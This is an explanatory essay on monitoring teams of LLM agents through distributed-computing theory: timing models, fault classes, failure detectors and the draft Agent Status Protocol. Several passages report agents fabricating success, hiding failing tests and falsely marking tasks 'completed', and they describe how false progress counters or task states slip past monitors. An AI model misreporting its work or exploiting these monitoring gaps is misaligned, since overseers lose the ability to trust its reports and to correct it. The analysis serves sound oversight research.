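# What asynchronous distributed computing theory implies for monitoring groups of LLM agents

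## How does a group of LLM agents correspond to a distributed system?

A distributed system is a collection of computers that work on a common task and coordinate only by sending each other messages. They cannot read each other's memory, and they have no shared clock to determine which of two events came first. Computer scientists have studied for about fifty years what such a system can still do when messages arrive late and some of the machines stop or misbehave. Their theorems are about *processes*, where a process is anything that keeps a private state, takes steps, and sends and receives messages.

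An LLM agent fits that description fairly well. It is a large language model plus the host software that runs the model in a loop. The host passes the model a text, and the model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, for example to edit a file, run a test or message another agent. The host carries out the request, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. In the theory's terms, the process is the model and its host together. Either part can fail alone, since the host can crash while the model still works, or keep running and pass on faulty output from the model.

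For example, four coding agents, A, B, C and D, might work on one software repository. A rewrites the database layer, B the web interface, C the tests and D the payment code. They send each other messages and edit shared files. A monitor, M, which may be a program, another model or a person, watches the messages, the files and the test results. It reports which agents it suspects are faulty and which it can show are faulty. M learns what an agent has done only from messages and files that reach it some time afterwards.

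Commercial products already have this structure. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature of the company's coding tool in which a lead agent starts several teammates. Each teammate has its own context window (the text a model can take in at once), a mailbox file for incoming messages, and access to a shared task list. A lock prevents two teammates from claiming the same task at once. Locks on a task list do not protect everything else the agents share. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, describes an agent that starts fixing a bug from the issue tracker that another agent resolved ten minutes earlier, and two agents that edit the same file, so that one set of changes is silently lost.

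*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) makes the most explicit comparison. It lists four properties that agent teams share with distributed systems: independence (each member has only a partial, local view), communication by messages, concurrency, and fallibility. It also notes that the match is poor in two respects, because agents communicate in natural language instead of a fixed protocol and their failures are often errors of meaning that occur with some probability. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an agent's output is a random sample, so the same input can yield different messages, and that meaning can drift over many exchanges with no visible error at any single step.

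These mismatches affect some parts of the theory more than others. They matter less for arguments about timing, which depend on when a message arrives and not on its wording. They matter more for arguments that compare what a process sent with what it should have sent, because those arguments need a specification and a prompt is a poor one.

### Timing

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, describe timing with two bounds. One, Δ, limits how long a message takes to arrive. The other, Φ, limits how many times faster one process can run than another. A system is *synchronous* if both bounds exist and its designers know them in advance. It is *asynchronous* if no such bounds exist. *Partial synchrony* covers two cases in between: the bounds exist but nobody knows them, or known bounds hold only from some unknown moment on. (Elsewhere, "asynchronous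 monitoring" can mean reviewing transcripts after the agents have acted, which is a different matter.)

In the paper's formal model, every process has a buffer. A process sends a message by placing it in the receiver's buffer, and receives by taking some of the waiting messages, possibly none, from its own. Claude Code's mailbox files work almost exactly this way. The host reports a message as sent once it has written it to the recipient's file, so the report doesn't show when the recipient will read it.

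In *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem*, kirancodes argues that agents count as asynchronous because a message usually waits until the receiver finishes its reasoning or its tool call, and neither has a time limit. Suppose A renames a database function and tells B and C. B is reasoning at length about a layout bug, and its host inserts new messages only when the turn ends. B then runs a test script with an accidental infinite loop. Meanwhile, C has hit the model provider's rate limit, so its host waits and retries. The network is working normally, but A can't tell when either of them will answer. Strictly, the formal model would class B as a slow processor rather than its message as slow. The distinction matters little here, since Dwork and colleagues cite earlier proofs that consensus can't be guaranteed when one process may crash and either processor speed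 or message delay is unbounded.

Holding a message until the agent's turn ends is a design choice. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026), agents built on Qwen models received a missing detail or a correction while they were still reasoning about a mathematics or image problem, and could use it without extra training. Accuracy fell when the correction came late, sometimes because the agent had already produced its answer. A host built this way would deliver A's message to B sooner, but it would not help with the infinite loop or the rate limit.

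An operator can bound the delay by killing slow agents, but this turns slow agents into stopped ones. Benchmarks routinely impose such cutoffs. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026), which tests how agents handle results that arrive while they work, ends every run after 2,400 seconds. Dwork and colleagues consider and reject the same shortcut, which is to guess Δ and declare every late process faulty. If the guess is too small, all the processes may soon count as faulty, and a protocol guarantees nothing about the decisions of faulty processes. Dwork and colleagues also do not assume that message times follow a probability distribution from which one could estimate Δ by experiment. That caution seems right for agents too, because response times shift with the task, the model and the provider's load.

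Lateness is also hard for the receiver to interpret. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected network faults into groups of agents and recorded what the receiver observed. A fixed delay appeared as a late message in 58.3% of runs and as a timeout in 41.7%. Message loss, temporary network partitions and connection resets also produced timeouts.

Of the three models, partial synchrony is probably closest to daily practice. Replies usually come within minutes, but sometimes a provider has an outage or a tool hangs, and nobody knows in advance when normal service will return. The asynchronous model is more cautious, because a guarantee proved under it holds however long the delays are.

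### Forced rounds

The program that calls the agents, usually called an orchestrator, can make them work in rounds. In each round, it gives A, B, C and D the same view of the repository, waits for all four replies, and applies them before starting the next round. If every agent answers, the group behaves like a synchronous system, and no old messages are still in transit when a new round starts. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) notes that waiting for every agent ties the speed of the whole system to its slowest member. If D never answers, the round never ends unless the orchestrator applies a timeout, which again requires guessing Δ.

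Forced waiting seems to help current agents. Zeng and colleagues gave nine agents 200 tasks in which a main agent hands parts of the work to subagents. In one mode, the main agent received each result separately while it kept working. In the other, it received all results together after every subagent had finished, which amounts to a forced round. Average task success was 26.0% with separate delivery and 29.7% with joint delivery. All nine agents did worse with separate delivery, by 1.0 to 6.0 percentage points.

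In one of the benchmark's examples, a subagent reports that the tests pass, and another subagent then cleans up the code. The first report no longer describes the repository, but no message marks it as outdated. In another run, the main agent gave its final answer while a subagent still held a required set of plans, and the shutdown cancelled that subagent. Telling three of the agents to rebuild their whole plan after every result raised their scores for handling such events by only 2.6 to 3.5 points out of 100. The benchmark's controller chose when results arrived, so the gap may be larger or smaller under natural delays.

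Mieczkowski and colleagues ran all their experiments in rounds. Teams of one to five copies of a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2) wrote twenty small Python functions in a shared repository with file locks. A program assigned the tasks before the start in one condition, and the agents claimed tasks themselves in the other.

The researchers compared the teams' speed with Amdahl's law, a classical ceiling on what extra workers can gain. If a fraction $p$ of the work can run in parallel on $s$ workers, the job runs at most

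$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

times as fast. For five agents that gives about 3.6 when 90% of the work is parallel and about 1.2 when 20% is. Preassigned teams followed the predicted order: highly parallel tasks gained most from extra agents, though less than the law allows, and highly serial ones gained next to nothing. Teams that organised themselves mostly lost time.

| Median over all runs | Preassigned tasks | Self-claimed tasks |
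|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to one agent | 1.36× | 0.88× |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Gap between slowest and average agent in a round | 2.64 s | 1.42 s |
| Growth in token use minus growth in speed | 0.02 | 1.17 |

A figure of 0.88 means the typical self-organised team was slower than a single agent. Its members wrote to the same file at the same time, overwrote a teammate's work from an earlier round, or started on a function before the functions it depended on existed. They also sent more messages and spent more rounds talking without finishing anything. In one run, three agents claimed the same task in the first round, and one planned to round numbers to three decimals while another planned to round to two. Self-organised teams did better only at coping with slow members, because a fast agent could pick up work that a slow one had not reached.

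The comparison overstates how well the self-organised teams did, because when some of their runs hit the limit on rounds, the researchers repeated those runs up to twice and dropped any that still failed. The preassigned tasks came from a sorting program, so the result does not show that a language model acting as leader would divide the work equally well.

All these conflicts arose while the agents ran in lockstep, with delays of a few seconds, so unbounded delay did not cause them. Rounds remove the doubt about whether a message is still coming, but agents that work at the same time from partial views can still conflict.

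### Kinds of fault

The theory ranks faults by how much a faulty process may do. In a *crash fault*, the mildest kind, the process works correctly until it stops for good, without announcing it. In an *omission fault*, the process keeps running but fails to send or receive some messages. In a *Byzantine fault*, the process may do anything, including sending false messages or sending conflicting messages to different receivers. Dwork and colleagues divide Byzantine faults by whether processes can sign their messages with signatures that others cannot forge. A protocol that withstands Byzantine faults also withstands the milder kinds, but it generally needs more processes.

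Agents can fail in each of these ways. D crashes when its host runs out of memory and dies. kirancodes would also count B's infinite loop as a crash, because an agent stuck in a tool that never returns has effectively stopped, even though its operating-system process is still alive. Some failures are easier to detect than the theory assumes. According to Anthropic, when a Claude Code teammate's turn ends on an error from the model provider, the teammate notifies the lead and includes the error text. A tool call that never returns would not trigger this notice, because the turn would not end.

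Byzantine faults include unintentional errors as well as sabotage, because the theory classifies agents by their conduct, not their motive. kirancodes counts an agent that has misread its instructions as Byzantine because it works against the others, even if unintentionally. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) likewise counts both faulty and adversarial agents as Byzantine. A useful narrower term is *commission fault*, in which a process sends a message that a correct process would not have sent. For example, D commits this fault if it reports that tests passed when it never ran them.

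The missing specification makes an agent's messages harder to check. In the formal model, a correct process follows a fixed table of states and steps, so anyone with the table can check a message against it. No such table exists for a task like "refactor the payment code". A monitor can check D's claim about the tests by running them, but it has to use judgment to decide whether D chose a sensible design.

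Zhou and colleagues tested how visible different faults are by applying 15,882 faults to messages between agents. Of those runs, 80.2% failed, though some had the right answer and failed only because the task also required the supporting evidence to arrive. Among the failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning the work went on with no immediate sign of trouble. The silent share was 76.2% for messages that arrived readable but with parts missing, and zero for missed deadlines. A monitor that only checks whether messages arrive on time would therefore catch missed deadlines but overlook most failures caused by incomplete messages.

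### Safety and liveness

The kind of property a monitor checks also affects what it can establish. Leslie Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) introduced the terms *safety*, meaning that nothing bad ever happens, and *liveness*, meaning that something good eventually happens. For example, "No commit with failing tests reaches the main branch" is a safety property, while "Every agent that claims a task eventually finishes it or gives it back" is a liveness property.

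*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes the distinction precise. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states. A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can make satisfy the property. For example, "no bad commit ever reaches the main branch" is a safety property, because once a bad commit has reached the branch, nothing later changes that fact. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. The paper also proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the team delivers a working release" splits into "the team never delivers a broken release" and "the team eventually delivers a release".

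M has only a finite log, in which it can catch a safety violation at an identifiable point if the log records the relevant state and M can recognise the violation. No finite log can refute a liveness property such as "D eventually answers", because D may still answer after an hour of silence. Operators work around this by setting deadlines, since "D answers within ten minutes" is a safety property that M can check. If D misses the deadline, M can conclude that D was late but can't tell whether it has stopped.

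Dwork and colleagues designed their protocols around the same division. Correct processes never reach conflicting decisions, however long messages are delayed, but they are guaranteed to finish only if the delays eventually stay within a bound.

### Suspecting, proving and agreeing

People who ask for a monitor that "detects faulty agents" may want any of three different things.

M can *suspect* D because D is silent or does poor work, and can withdraw the suspicion if D turns out to have been slow. A component that keeps a revisable list of suspects is called a failure detector, and its accuracy depends on timing. M can also try to *prove* that D is at fault, with evidence that would convince someone who trusts neither of them. Proof hardly depends on timing, but it requires a rule that D broke and a record of the breach that nobody could have forged. In an asynchronous system, D's silence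 alone is never such a record, because a slow message would explain it equally well.

The agents may instead need to *agree* on something, such as which version of the database layer to merge, even though one of them is faulty. Whether they can agree depends on how many members are faulty relative to the size of the group, and a guarantee that they will finish also depends on timing. Nobody needs to know which member is faulty. A, B and C may settle on the right version without learning that D's test report was false. Conversely, M may have proof against D while the other three still disagree about what to merge.

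## Can a monitor tell a stopped agent from a slow one?

Suppose M suspects D after ten minutes of silence. In one run, D's host crashes at noon, and M correctly suspects D at 12:10. In another, D is healthy but starts an eleven-minute test suite at noon. M has received the same messages by 12:10 in both runs, so it wrongly suspects D in the second.

Whether M waits ten minutes or any other length of time before suspecting D, there is a run in which a healthy D stays silent slightly longer. A cleverer rule, based on D's history or the kind of task, has the same problem, because it must still suspect a crashed D at some point. Asking D whether it is still there doesn't help, since the answer can also be late. M can rule out false suspicions by never suspecting anyone, but then it misses every real crash.

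Computer scientists call this an indistinguishability argument, and it can be repeated. When D's late message arrives, M withdraws its suspicion. But D might crash right afterwards, so M must be ready to suspect it again after some further silence, and a healthy D's next message may take even longer to arrive. With no bound on delays, M may keep making this mistake forever. The argument fails only if M has a second, prompt source of information about D. For example, an operating system can report at once when a process exits, as long as M runs on the same machine as D. If M runs on another machine, the report is one more message that can be late.

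### What a detector can promise

In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, Chandra and Toueg (1996) assumed that failure detectors make mistakes and asked how many mistakes a group can tolerate and still reach consensus, meaning that all correct processes decide on the same proposed value. In their model, each process has its own failure detector, which keeps a list of processes suspected of having crashed. Two detectors may list different suspects, and each may add and remove the same suspect any number of times. The definitions restrict only what a detector's lists may contain over time, not how the detector works.

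Completeness requires a failure detector to eventually suspect processes that have crashed. Under *strong completeness*, every crashed process is eventually suspected permanently by every correct process, and under *weak completeness*, by at least one. Completeness alone is not useful, because a detector that always suspects every process satisfies it.

Accuracy restricts false suspicions and comes in four forms:

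- *Strong accuracy*: no process suspects another before it crashes.
- *Weak accuracy*: there is at least one correct process that nobody ever suspects.
- *Eventual strong accuracy*: from some time on, no correct process suspects any other correct process.
- *Eventual weak accuracy*: from some time on, there is at least one correct process that no correct process suspects.

Two forms of completeness and four of accuracy make eight classes. Two of them have a symbol but no name.

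| | Strong accuracy | Weak accuracy | Eventual strong accuracy | Eventual weak accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong completeness | Perfect (P) | Strong (S) | Eventually Perfect (◇P) | Eventually Strong (◇S) |
| Weak completeness | Q | Weak (W) | ◇Q | Eventually Weak (◇W) |

The lower row is equivalent to the upper one. If the processes keep sending each other their lists of suspects, each process can add the suspects on the lists it receives and remove the sender of each list, since the sender must have been alive to send it. This turns weak completeness into strong completeness and preserves all four kinds of accuracy, so there are only four distinct classes.

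With a Strong detector, a group can reach consensus even if all but one of its members crash. Everyone waits for the one process that nobody suspects, and that process passes the same information to all. With the eventual classes, a majority of the processes must be correct. Suppose A, B, C and D must choose a version of the database layer, and any two of them may crash. A and B hear nothing from C and D, suspect them, and have to decide without them, because C and D may have crashed. C and D reason the same way about A and B. If the messages between the two pairs were only late, the group has chosen two versions. An eventual detector permits this because its mistakes only have to stop at some later time. Requiring three of the four agents for every decision would prevent the split, but the group could then survive only one crash.

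Chandra and Toueg also asked how little information about crashes is enough to solve consensus. They call one detector *weaker* than another if some algorithm can compute its output from the other's. In a companion paper with Vassos Hadzilacos, they proved that any detector that makes consensus solvable can be converted into an Eventually Weak one. An Eventually Weak detector is enough when a majority of processes are correct, so it is the *weakest failure detector* for consensus in that setting. It may still wrongly suspect every correct process but one forever.

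The hierarchy is misleading for groups that must survive any number of crashes. In *A Realistic Look At Failure Detectors*, Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and Guerraoui point out that the definitions allow detectors whose output depends on future crashes, such as one that lists from the start every process that will ever crash. Among detectors whose output depends only on the past, they show that the Perfect class is the weakest that solves consensus with any number of crashes, if no two processes may decide differently, even when one of them crashes after deciding. No process can safely decide before hearing from every process that is still alive. If A decided without hearing from D, every process except D might then crash, and D might decide differently. So a team of agents that must reach this kind of agreement even if all but one of them crash needs, in effect, a monitor that is never wrong.

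In a purely asynchronous system, nobody can build even an Eventually Weak detector. The argument about M and D doesn't quite prove this, because it concerns one particular agent, while eventual weak accuracy only requires that the group eventually stop suspecting at least one correct agent, no matter which. Chandra and Toueg prove it indirectly. If a program could implement such a detector without timing assumptions, running their consensus algorithm on top of it would guarantee consensus despite one crash, which Fischer, Lynch and Paterson had proved impossible in 1985.

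### A timeout that grows

Partial synchrony is enough to build the Eventually Perfect class, with a method that Chandra and Toueg adapted from Dwork and colleagues. Applied to M and its four agents, it works as follows:

1. Each agent regularly sends M a short "alive" message, usually called a heartbeat.
2. M keeps a separate timeout for each agent. If M hears nothing from D for that long, it adds D to its list of suspects.
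3. If a heartbeat from D arrives while D is on the list, M removes D and lengthens D's timeout by a fixed amount.

Completeness holds because D sends no heartbeats after it crashes. M times out after the last one arrives, and no later heartbeat makes it withdraw the suspicion.

For accuracy, M must wrongly suspect a healthy D only finitely many times. Under partial synchrony, there is some moment after which the gap between consecutive heartbeats from D never exceeds some bound B. Every mistake lengthens the timeout, so infinitely many mistakes would eventually make it longer than B. Once the timeout is longer than B and that moment has passed, M can't time out on a healthy D again, so the number of mistakes is finite.

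The number of mistakes M can make depends on how fast the timeout grows. Suppose the timeout starts at 60 seconds and the longest gap between messages, once delays have settled, is 40 minutes. If M adds 60 seconds after each mistake, it can make up to 39 more mistakes from then on. If it doubles the timeout instead, it makes at most six, but the timeout can reach 3,840 seconds, so M would take over an hour to detect a real crash. M also can't determine whether it has made its last mistake, because nothing in the messages shows when delays have settled.

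Heartbeats can be relayed through other processes. *Minimal System Conditions to Implement Unreliable Failure Detectors*, by Fernández, Jiménez and Arévalo, shows that an Eventually Perfect detector needs a path, direct or relayed, from every correct process to every other along links whose delays eventually settle. An Eventually Strong detector needs only one correct process that can reach all the others this way. The paper also cites an earlier proof that detectors whose accuracy must hold from the start, such as Perfect and Strong, can't be built even if the delays on every link eventually settle. Until the delays settle, M is in the same position as in the noon example.

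### Measuring how often a monitor is wrong

A detector that notices a crash after an hour still satisfies the definition of completeness. Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, therefore proposed measures that an operator can use. *Detection time* runs from the crash to the moment the detector begins to suspect the process permanently. *Mistake recurrence time* runs from the start of one false suspicion to the start of the next, and its average is the inverse of the *mistake rate*. *Mistake duration* is how long a false suspicion lasts. *Query accuracy* is the probability that the detector is right about a healthy process at a random moment, but it doesn't show how often mistakes occur. A detector that alternates between 12 seconds of trust and 4 of suspicion has a query accuracy of 75%. One that alternates between 3 seconds of trust and 1 of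 suspicion has the same query accuracy but makes four times as many mistakes.

Take a hypothetical D that reports to M after every step and starts the next step immediately. Its step times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 20 seconds and σ = 1, so about two thirds of the steps take between 7 and 54 seconds, and a few take far longer. The probability that a step exceeds a timeout of $t$ seconds is

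$$P(T>t) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(t/20)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 3.66% for a timeout of 120 seconds and 0.034% for 600 seconds. Over 5,000 steps, or about 46 hours of work, the two timeouts compare as follows.

| | 120-second timeout | 600-second timeout |
|---|---|---|
| False suspicions | about 183 | about 2 |
| Average time between them | 15 minutes | 27 hours |
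| Average duration of each | 73 seconds | 203 seconds |
| Share of time M wrongly suspects D | 8.1% | 0.2% |
| Wait after D's last report before M suspects a crash | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |

The longer timeout removes about 99% of the false suspicions but takes five times as long to detect a crash. The remaining false suspicions last longer because only very slow steps cause them. How likely a suspicion is to be right also depends on how often D crashes. If ten crashes occurred over the same work, about one suspicion in nineteen would be right with the short timeout, compared with about six in seven with the long one.

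Chen and colleagues also found two flaws in the usual fixed timeout, which starts counting when a heartbeat arrives. When a heartbeat arrives unusually fast, the clock starts early, so M is more likely to suspect D falsely before the next one arrives. And if D's last heartbeat before a crash is slow, M starts counting late. Their detector instead counts from the scheduled sending times. With a heartbeat every η seconds and an allowance of δ, it detects every crash within η + δ, however slow the last heartbeat was. No other detector with the same heartbeat rate and the same limit on detection time has better query accuracy. The analysis assumes that delays follow a probability distribution, an assumption Dwork and colleagues had declined to make. The detector also needs a sender that keeps to a schedule, such as a host with a timer, so it can't rely on an agent that reports when it finishes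 a step.

### Levels of suspicion

When a failure detector outputs a list of suspects, all its users share one cut-off. *The φ Accrual Failure Detector* (Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues, 2004) proposes that the detector output a number instead and let each user choose a threshold. The number must grow without limit if the process has crashed, and must stay below some bound and keep returning to zero if the process is correct.

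Their detector stores the most recent gaps between heartbeats, fits a normal distribution to them and computes

$$\varphi = -\log_{10} P_{\text{later}}(t),$$

where $t$ is the time since the last heartbeat and $P_{\text{later}}(t)$ is the estimated probability that a healthy process would stay silent for longer than that. A threshold of φ = 1 corresponds to about one false suspicion in ten heartbeats, 2 to one in a hundred, and 3 to one in a thousand. These figures are not the probability that D is alive, which also depends on how often D crashes.

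A monitor can match its reaction to the suspicion level. In an example from Hayashibara and colleagues, a coordinating process stops sending new jobs to a silent worker at a low level, gives the worker's unfinished jobs to others at a moderate level, and drops the worker at a high level.

Hayashibara and colleagues tested the detector for a week on a connection between Switzerland and Japan, sending nearly six million heartbeats at about ten per second. Neither machine failed, so every suspicion was false. The network lost about 0.4% of the heartbeats, mostly in bursts, the longest of which lasted about two minutes. For a given detection time, the detector was wrong about as often as Chen and colleagues' was. Hayashibara and colleagues state explicitly that using a suspicion level doesn't remove the limits of asynchronous systems.

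The φ scale is only as accurate as the fitted distribution. Akka's *PhiAccrualFailureDetector*, part of a software library for distributed programs, also uses a normal distribution, which would be a poor choice for the hypothetical D. D's step times have a mean of 33 seconds and a standard deviation of 43. With a normal distribution fitted to these values, φ reaches 3 after about 167 seconds, which should mean 5 false suspicions in 5,000 steps, but there would be about 85. After 600 seconds of silence, φ would be about 39, which implies that such a silence is practically impossible, although about one healthy step in 3,000 takes that long.

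### Thirteen detectors on real network traces

Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini published the broadest comparison of such detectors, *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?*, in November 2026. They noted that earlier evaluations had used different networks and settings and had usually compared a new detector with only a few others. They implemented thirteen detectors, including Chen's and the φ detector, and used four machines in Sweden, Poland and Belgium. One machine monitored the other three, which sent 10 or 100 heartbeats per second, and each recording ran for 24 hours. Ten detectors could be compared on identical recordings. They simulated crashes in these recordings by suppressing a machine's heartbeats for 30 seconds. The other three detectors had to run live because they send their own probes or exchange information.

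The table gives the lowest mistake rate, in false suspicions per second, among the ten replayed detectors. The crashes were simulated, and the machines were under moderate load.

| Longest acceptable detection time | 100 heartbeats per second | 10 heartbeats per second |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 0.064 | 7.51 |
| 100 ms | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| 200 ms | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| 500 ms | 0.0074 | 0.0044 |
| 2,000 ms | 0.00049 | 0.00021 |

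At 100 heartbeats per second, waiting 2 seconds instead of 100 milliseconds reduced mistakes from about one every 20 seconds to one every 34 minutes. More frequent heartbeats helped a great deal when detection had to be very fast, but the slower rate did slightly better when detection could take 200 milliseconds or more.

No detector was the most accurate in every test. Wang and colleagues compared detectors under eight test conditions using two measures of accuracy, which gave sixteen comparisons for each time limit. A detector called 2W was the most accurate in twelve of them with 500 milliseconds allowed, and in ten with 2,000 milliseconds. It uses both a long history of heartbeats and a very short one, so it can adjust to a sudden change in delay without losing its record of typical delays. With 200 milliseconds allowed, six different detectors were each the most accurate at least once.

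A history of past heartbeats guarantees little about when the next one will arrive. In one of the recordings, a machine whose heartbeats normally arrived about every 10 milliseconds went silent for 219.7 seconds, though it was up the whole time. In that recording, 99.9% of the gaps were shorter than 68 milliseconds. This silence lowered query accuracy more than any difference in load between the machines did.

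The ranking is probably weak evidence about LLM agents, because it comes from four machines with delays of milliseconds. A monitor of LLM agents should still have to trade speed for accuracy, though, and should still see rare long silences.

### Do the delays of LLM agents settle?

The proof for the growing timeout needs the gaps between D's messages to eventually stay below some bound, and whether they do depends largely on what sends the messages. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for status reports in multi-agent systems, applies heartbeats and timeouts to LLM agents. If D's host sends heartbeats from a separate timer, the gaps should stay short whatever D is working on, and the assumption is about as reasonable as for any other program. But the timer keeps running while a model call hangs or a script loops, so these heartbeats show only that the host is alive. If D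 reports only after each completed step, a silence can also mean that the model or a tool has stalled, but the gaps then depend on how long each step takes.

Those gaps vary enormously. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from 43 developers over roughly eight months. The model's part of a step was usually short, with a median output of 214 tokens, which takes around five seconds at the measured speeds. The 430,000 tool calls lasted from milliseconds to hours. Only 4% took longer than a minute, but these made up 85% of all tool time. A monitor with a one-minute timeout on tool calls would have raised about 17,000 false alarms, or four per session on average. For Claude Code, *TraceLab* calculates tool time from the moments of call and return, so some of the long calls may include time spent waiting for a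 person's approval, which M could not distinguish from a slow tool.

*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) measured ten agent applications and found run times from seconds to several hours. In half of them, tools and other components took up more of the critical path than the language model. According to *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), tool calls range from a quick look at a file to handing work to a subagent, which can run for a long time.

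Strictly speaking, even the well-behaved hypothetical D violates the assumption. A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so some step will eventually exceed any fixed timeout, and a monitor that keeps raising its timeout will never stop making mistakes entirely. This is mostly harmless, because the mistakes become very rare. At a timeout of 1,920 seconds, there would be about 400,000 steps, or five months of continuous work, before the next mistake on average. Chandra and Toueg similarly concede that in real systems a detector doesn't have to be accurate forever, only long enough for the group to finish its task.

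A change of task is a bigger problem. Suppose D moves from small edits to database migrations, and its median step time rises from 20 to 60 seconds while σ stays the same. Over 5,000 steps, the 600-second timeout now gives about 53 false suspicions instead of about 2, and the 120-second timeout gives about 1,220. M could lengthen the timeout after each mistake, but the timeout would stay long when D went back to small edits. One three-hour job could then leave M unable to detect a crash for three hours. Detectors that use only recent gaps, like φ, adapt to both slower and faster steps. But they lose the guarantee that the mistakes will stop, because each change of task can cause new ones.

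M can better distinguish a stopped D from a slow one if it has information about what D is doing. Zhu and colleagues found that a tool's name poorly predicts how long a call will take, since the same shell tool may list a directory or run a full test suite. They suggest predicting the time from the requested operation and recent calls. The host can report to M which command it has started, and M can then allow thirty minutes for a test suite and ten seconds for a directory listing.

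The host can also create the missing bound. If it stops every tool call after ten minutes and every model call, retries included, after five, then a step with one of each takes little more than fifteen minutes, whatever the task. After a timeout, D receives an error message and carries on, which is much less disruptive than killing D. Jobs that need longer can run in the background while D checks on them from time to time. The bound holds only while the host keeps running at a normal speed. If someone closes the laptop it runs on, D is silent until the laptop wakes, and M cannot distinguish this from a crash.

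## What can a monitor learn about an agent that still responds?

Heartbeats that D's host sends from a timer show only that the host is running. They would look the same whether D was writing good code, rerunning a test that always fails, or reporting results it had made up.

Cloud software has a similar blind spot. Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines, sends them regular "liveness probes" and restarts any that don't respond. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, object that such checks treat health as a yes-or-no property that an outsider can observe. An agent can return HTTP status 200, the web's code for a successful request, with a wrong answer attached. Conventional platforms also trust a program's report of its own status, which is risky with agents that sometimes fabricate success. (A "liveness probe" checks only that a program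 is running, not liveness in Lamport's sense.)

M would ideally distinguish four states.

| State of D | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | The host has crashed | Missing heartbeats, after a delay |
| Running without progress | D reruns the same failing test for hours | A measure of finished work |
| Progressing with degraded work | D finishes its tasks, but with far more bugs than last week | Checks on the quality of many outputs |
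| Deliberately deceptive | D hides a failing test and reports success | Records that D can't alter |

The failure detectors in the last section deal only with stopped agents.

### Status reports and progress counters

The draft *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* of October 2026 covers more of these states. Agents send short events to a status server, which corresponds to M. Each agent declares a heartbeat interval of 1 to 300 seconds, and if the server receives nothing from it for 2.5 intervals, the server marks it "unreachable", a label agents can't apply to themselves. The draft doesn't require the server to lengthen the timeout after wrongly marking an agent unreachable, so the proof for growing timeouts doesn't cover it.

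To detect an agent that runs without making progress, the draft recommends sending heartbeats from the host's main work loop, with a counter that goes up after each completed step, such as a model call, a tool call or a message. An agent can also declare a stall time. If one of its tasks is marked as working or retrying, and the counter hasn't risen for that long, the server marks the agent "stalled" until the counter rises again.

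Sometimes D has a good reason to do nothing, such as waiting for a person to approve a database migration. The draft has separate task states for waiting for input, approval, another agent's result and a place in the queue. None of these states triggers the stall rule.

Other components can also report on D. If the supervisor program that runs D reports a crash, its report overrides D's last status until D sends something new. If B's calls to D keep timing out, B can report that too, but the server shows B's report next to D's own report that it is healthy, without replacing it. An operator or a safety filter can also impose restrictions such as quarantine, which D can't lift. The draft leaves open whether several peers who agree should be able to override what D reports about its health.

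ASP is a version 0.1 proposal that no standards body has endorsed. Everything beyond the basic heartbeat timeout is optional. The draft includes a worked example and a dashboard with illustrative data but no evaluation, so there is no evidence yet on how often the stall rule would be wrong.

### When the progress signal is false

Suppose D declares a stall time of ten minutes and then starts a thirty-minute test suite. The counter doesn't change while the tests run, so the server wrongly marks D as stalled for the last twenty minutes. The draft recommends setting stall times by agent and type of task, which requires predicting how long tools will take.

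A loop causes the opposite error. D edits a function, runs the tests, sees the same failure and undoes the edit, over and over. If it completes a step every 20 seconds, the counter rises by 180 an hour and the stall rule never applies. D's reports are true, because it did carry out every step. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) studies such loops, in which an agent repeats costly actions with no effective limit. In one of its code examples, the program keeps calling the model as long as its responses include web search requests.

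Agent frameworks mostly handle loops with simple rules. According to *The cognitive companion* (2026), LangGraph stops an agent after 25 steps by default, while OpenHands looks for five fixed patterns of stagnation. A step limit ends loops, but it also ends long jobs that are going well.

A compromised host could raise the counter with every heartbeat. The server couldn't detect this from the events alone, because the draft excludes prompts and outputs from them. M could compare the counter with the model provider's record of calls, but that record also shows only that D was busy.

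False task states may be a bigger problem, because they switch the stall rule on and off. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, asked models to label each message in simulated customer-service tasks with the current stage, and checked the labels against the state of the simulated system. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were correct at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but only 6% to 12% in between, when they mostly named a stage they had already passed. GPT-6 Astra's mid-task labels were always correct once the researchers disregarded a formatting error, but its labels after finishing were correct only 48% of the time.

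In a separate scripted test, Wang, Wang and Wu took away a tool the model needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. Under ASP, an agent in this position should report its task as "delegated". If it reports "completed" instead, the stall rule no longer applies to that task, and the draft doesn't allow a completed task to change state.

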